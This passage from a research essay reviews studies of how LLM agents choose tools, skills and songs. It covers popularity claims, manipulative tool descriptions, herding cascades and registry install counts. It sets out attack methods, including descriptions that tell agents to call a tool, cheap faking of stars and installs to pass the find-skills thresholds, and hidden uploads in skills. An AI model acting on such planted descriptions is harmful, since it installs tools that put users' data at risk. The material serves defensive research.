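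The size of the number made almost no difference. GPT-4.1's ratio was 1.25 for 10,000 users and 1.27 for 10 million, and 1.18 for 1,000 stars and 1.16 for 100,000. The model seems to have responded to the presence of a popularity claim, not its size. However, only one tool in each pair had a number, so the experiment does not show how an agent would choose between a tool with 1,000 stars and one with 100,000.

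Name-dropping had a somewhat larger effect on GPT-4.1. Sentences such as "Developed by Google" gave ratios between 1.29 and 1.44, and recommendations from well-known people gave ratios between 1.09 and 1.42. The effect on Qwen2.5-7B was again small. A company's name indicates reputation, not popularity, so these results don't measure the effect of star or download counts.

Faghih and colleagues then tested ten models on a larger set of 658 requests. The table shows how often models correctly used the edited tool and the original.

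| Model | "Trusted by over 100,000 users worldwide" | "Trusted by OpenAI" | "The most effective function … should be called whenever possible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 58.8% v. 27.3% | 76.0% v. 8.8% | 87.2% v. 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64.7% v. 51.4% | 61.6% v. 48.0% | 87.5% v. 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.0% v. 43.0% | 45.4% v. 42.6% | 83.5% v. 4.4% |
| ToolACE-2-8B | 40.7% v. 41.3% | 41.4% v. 41.6% | 65.1% v. 18.9% |
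| Average of ten models | 51.8% v. 43.6% | 55.1% v. 39.4% | 81.8% v. 7.3% |

An attacker who can write the description therefore has little reason to claim many users, because telling the agent to use the tool works far better. The effect of the claim also varied widely between models. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini used the tool that claimed many users about twice as often as the one without the claim, while ToolACE-2-8B showed no preference.

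*BiasBusters* (2025) reports that promotional wording had little consistent influence on models' choice of tools. Part of the study looked for correlations between tools' features and how often models selected them. A promotional sentence may matter less when two descriptions already differ in many ways than when they are otherwise identical.

*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) measured the effect of popularity claims separately from other kinds of praise. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, had to call one of two tools. Wang fixed the hypotheses and analysis in advance. The popularity claim was a phrase without a number, such as "A popular weather forecast tool among agent developers". The table shows how many percentage points each kind of praise added to a tool's share of choices.

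| Praise | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Superlative ("world-class") | +31 | +39 |
| Popularity | +18 | +16 |
| Approval by experts | +7 | +24 |
| Promised results ("Leave your users delighted") | +6 | +4 |
| All four together | +44 | +43 |

These results come from 11 types of task for nano and three for mini. Wang had set aside three more types for a final test. All four kinds of praise together still had a clear effect in that test (35 points for nano and 31 for mini), but no single kind did after correction for multiple tests. The test could reliably detect only effects of at least 16 to 26 points, so it might have missed a popularity effect of 18 points. The evidence that a bare claim of popularity influences agents is so far suggestive but not firm.

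In an earlier, exploratory study with more models, popularity claims added 11 to 21 points for DeepSeek-V3, o4-mini and GPT-5.4-mini but only 1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the same study, showing star ratings reduced the share of choices going to the tool with the more promotional description by 13 to 42 points, depending on the model. Agents may therefore take ratings into account when they see them, though a rating is an average grade rather than a count of users.

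A tool's position in the list mattered much more than a claim of popularity. When the two listings were identical, nano and mini chose the first roughly 86% of the time and the second 14%. Faghih and colleagues found a similar preference in GPT-4.1, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first of two neutral listings only 21% of the time. If a registry lists the most popular results first, an agent that prefers the first listing could favour popular extensions without seeing any counts.

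### Music Lab with language models

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* reports an October 2026 experiment in which Hashemi, Ji and colleagues repeated Music Lab with 13 language models instead of people. They used 48 newly generated songs, with titles and lyrics but no sound. Each agent saw the 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. Each recommendation added one to the count that the next agent saw for that song.

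Each model had 17 separate worlds. In one, 1,440 agents saw no counts. In the other 16, which had 720 agents each, agents saw counts beside the titles. Eight of those worlds listed the titles in random order, and eight listed them by count. The experiment used 168,480 agents in total. Each agent had its own invented age, background and musical taste, but all agents in a world used the same model.

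The researchers compared a song's share of recommendations in a world with counts, *p*, with its share in the world without them, *q*. They combined the differences across all songs using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*),

which is zero when the two sets of shares are identical. The average divergence for the models was about nine times the human figure from the original Music Lab when titles were in random order, and about four times when popular songs came first.

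These ratios exaggerate how much further the models' choices moved, because divergence grows faster than the shift in shares. Suppose two songs each get 50% without counts. The divergence is 0.08 if counts change the split to 70–30 and 0.37 if they change it to 90–10. The second shift is twice as large as the first, but its divergence is four and a half times as large. A divergence nine times as large might therefore correspond to shifts about three times as large.

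Models without step-by-step reasoning diverged 2.4 times as much as reasoning models when titles were in random order, and 3.2 times as much when popular songs came first. With popular songs first, GPT-5 came close to the human level, while the small Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far. Models that scored higher on a general capability index tended to follow popularity less. The rank correlation between capability and divergence was −0.85 with popular songs first and −0.55 in random order, though the second figure is less certain. All 13 models are older than the current leading models, which may be less susceptible.

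Early luck also had a lasting influence. For every model in the ranked condition, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' appeal did. In the human experiments, popularity moved closer to the songs' appeal during the second half in 15 of 16 worlds. The models showed no such general tendency, though it might have appeared in a longer experiment.

Hashemi and colleagues also checked whether the models simply preferred titles near the top. Without counts, most models chose about equally often from every position, so the effect of ranking was probably not just a habit of picking the first items. Order had a strong effect with two tools, but those tools were identical and gave the models nothing else to choose by, unlike the 48 different titles.

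The comparison with people is only approximate, because the original participants listened to songs and could try as many as they liked. The agents had to choose four songs from their titles alone, and the effects were weaker when they could choose 12. Still, an agent searching a skill registry is in a similar position to the agents in the experiment, because it sees many short listings and looks at only a few in detail. If thousands of agents choose by install count and each choice adds an install, a few early installs, genuine or fake, could have a lasting effect.

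### What an agent sees when it chooses

Star and download counts can influence an agent directly only if it sees them, and it often doesn't. According to *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026), once a user has connected some MCP servers, the model receives each server's name and its tools' names, descriptions and input formats. This information doesn't include stars or downloads. Agents also choose between installed skills by name and description.

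A high count matters earlier, when someone decides what to install. Increasingly, that may be an agent. Vercel offers a skill called find-skills that helps agents search skills.sh. According to the copy on Claude Marketplaces, a directory of extensions, find-skills tells the agent to search only if the site's install leaderboard doesn't cover the user's need. It then gives the agent three checks:

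- prefer skills with at least 1,000 installs, and be cautious about those with fewer than 100;
- trust official sources such as Anthropic and Microsoft more than unknown authors;
- be sceptical of skills from repositories with fewer than 100 stars.

Other people have republished these instructions, and skills.sh lists a user's copy with the same thresholds. An agent that follows them uses popularity because it was instructed to, whatever preferences it learned in training.

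Attackers can also aim for fixed thresholds. At ten cents each, 100 stars cost about $10. Skills.sh discards repeated install reports from the same source within an hour, so one computer would need about six weeks to fake 1,000 installs, but 50 computers with different addresses could do it in 20 hours if the site made no other checks. The preference for official sources is harder to exploit because an attacker would have to take over a trusted account.

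Popularity may also influence a model through its training data, since widely used packages appear in more code and tutorials. *BiasBusters* tested a related effect by training a model further on text that favoured one tool, and the model then chose that tool more often, though never in a dominant share of cases. Removing counts from search results would not remove a preference learned in training.

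Shen and colleagues proposed varying packages' star and download counts and having coding agents choose among them. No published study appears to have run such an experiment with packages, skills or MCP servers. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026) tested claims in skill descriptions, such as "This skill is trusted by all agents", not registry counts. In *Skill Roulette*, Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) plan 20,400 trials with Claude Code, Codex and two other coding agents, varying names, descriptions, the number of available skills and the wording of tasks, but not popularity. The closest existing evidence is Silverfort's single trial with its own agent.

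### Popular choices and unsafe choices

An agent that follows popularity does not necessarily make unsafe choices. Suppose it must choose between two skills, one of them malicious, and picks the one with the higher count 68% of the time. That is roughly the preference that popularity claims produced in nano. If the malicious skill has the higher count in 30% of such pairs, the agent installs it in

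0.3 × 68% + 0.7 × 32% ≈ 43%

of cases, which is better than the 50% it would get by choosing at random. If the malicious skill has the higher count in 70% of pairs, the figure is 57%. The same habit helps in one registry and does harm in another.

On skills.sh, following the find-skills rule on installs would probably have only a small benefit. Based on the earlier comparison of scanner verdicts, an agent that followed it would avoid about three flagged skills in every hundred, and many of those flags would be false alarms.

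None of the experiments on tool choice included malicious tools, but Wang tested two kinds of bad choice. In the first, one tool could not do the job. Praise never led nano or mini to choose a tool that lacked the right region or language. When the tool's numerical limit was too low for the task, all four kinds of praise together raised nano's share of wrong choices from 16% to 51% and mini's from 0% to 21%.

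In the second, the praised tool requested access to data that the task didn't need. Praise increased how often that tool was chosen by at most 3 percentage points. This is mildly reassuring, because unnecessary access puts data at risk. But the prompts included an explicit statement that the task needed no personal data, which users rarely provide. The tools also disclosed the access they requested, unlike a skill that hides an upload in its script.

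Agents can also choose an unsafe version of a popular package. Stars apply to the whole project, so they can't distinguish a vulnerable version from a fixed one. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, examined 117,062 changes that agents and people had made to the packages a program depends on. Agents selected versions with known vulnerabilities in 2.46% of cases. On the study's measure of net security impact, agents' changes made security slightly worse overall (−98), while people's changes improved it (+1,316). These totals depend partly on which tasks people gave to agents, since developers may do more security updates themselves.

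Researchers could test both questions at once by giving an agent pairs of skills that do the same job. In some pairs, both skills would be harmless; in others, one would contain a hidden upload to a dummy server. Researchers would randomly assign the higher count to one skill in each pair and swap the order of the listings. The harmless pairs would show how strongly the agent follows the count. The mixed pairs would show how often a high count leads it to install the harmful skill, and whether reading the files first changes its choice.
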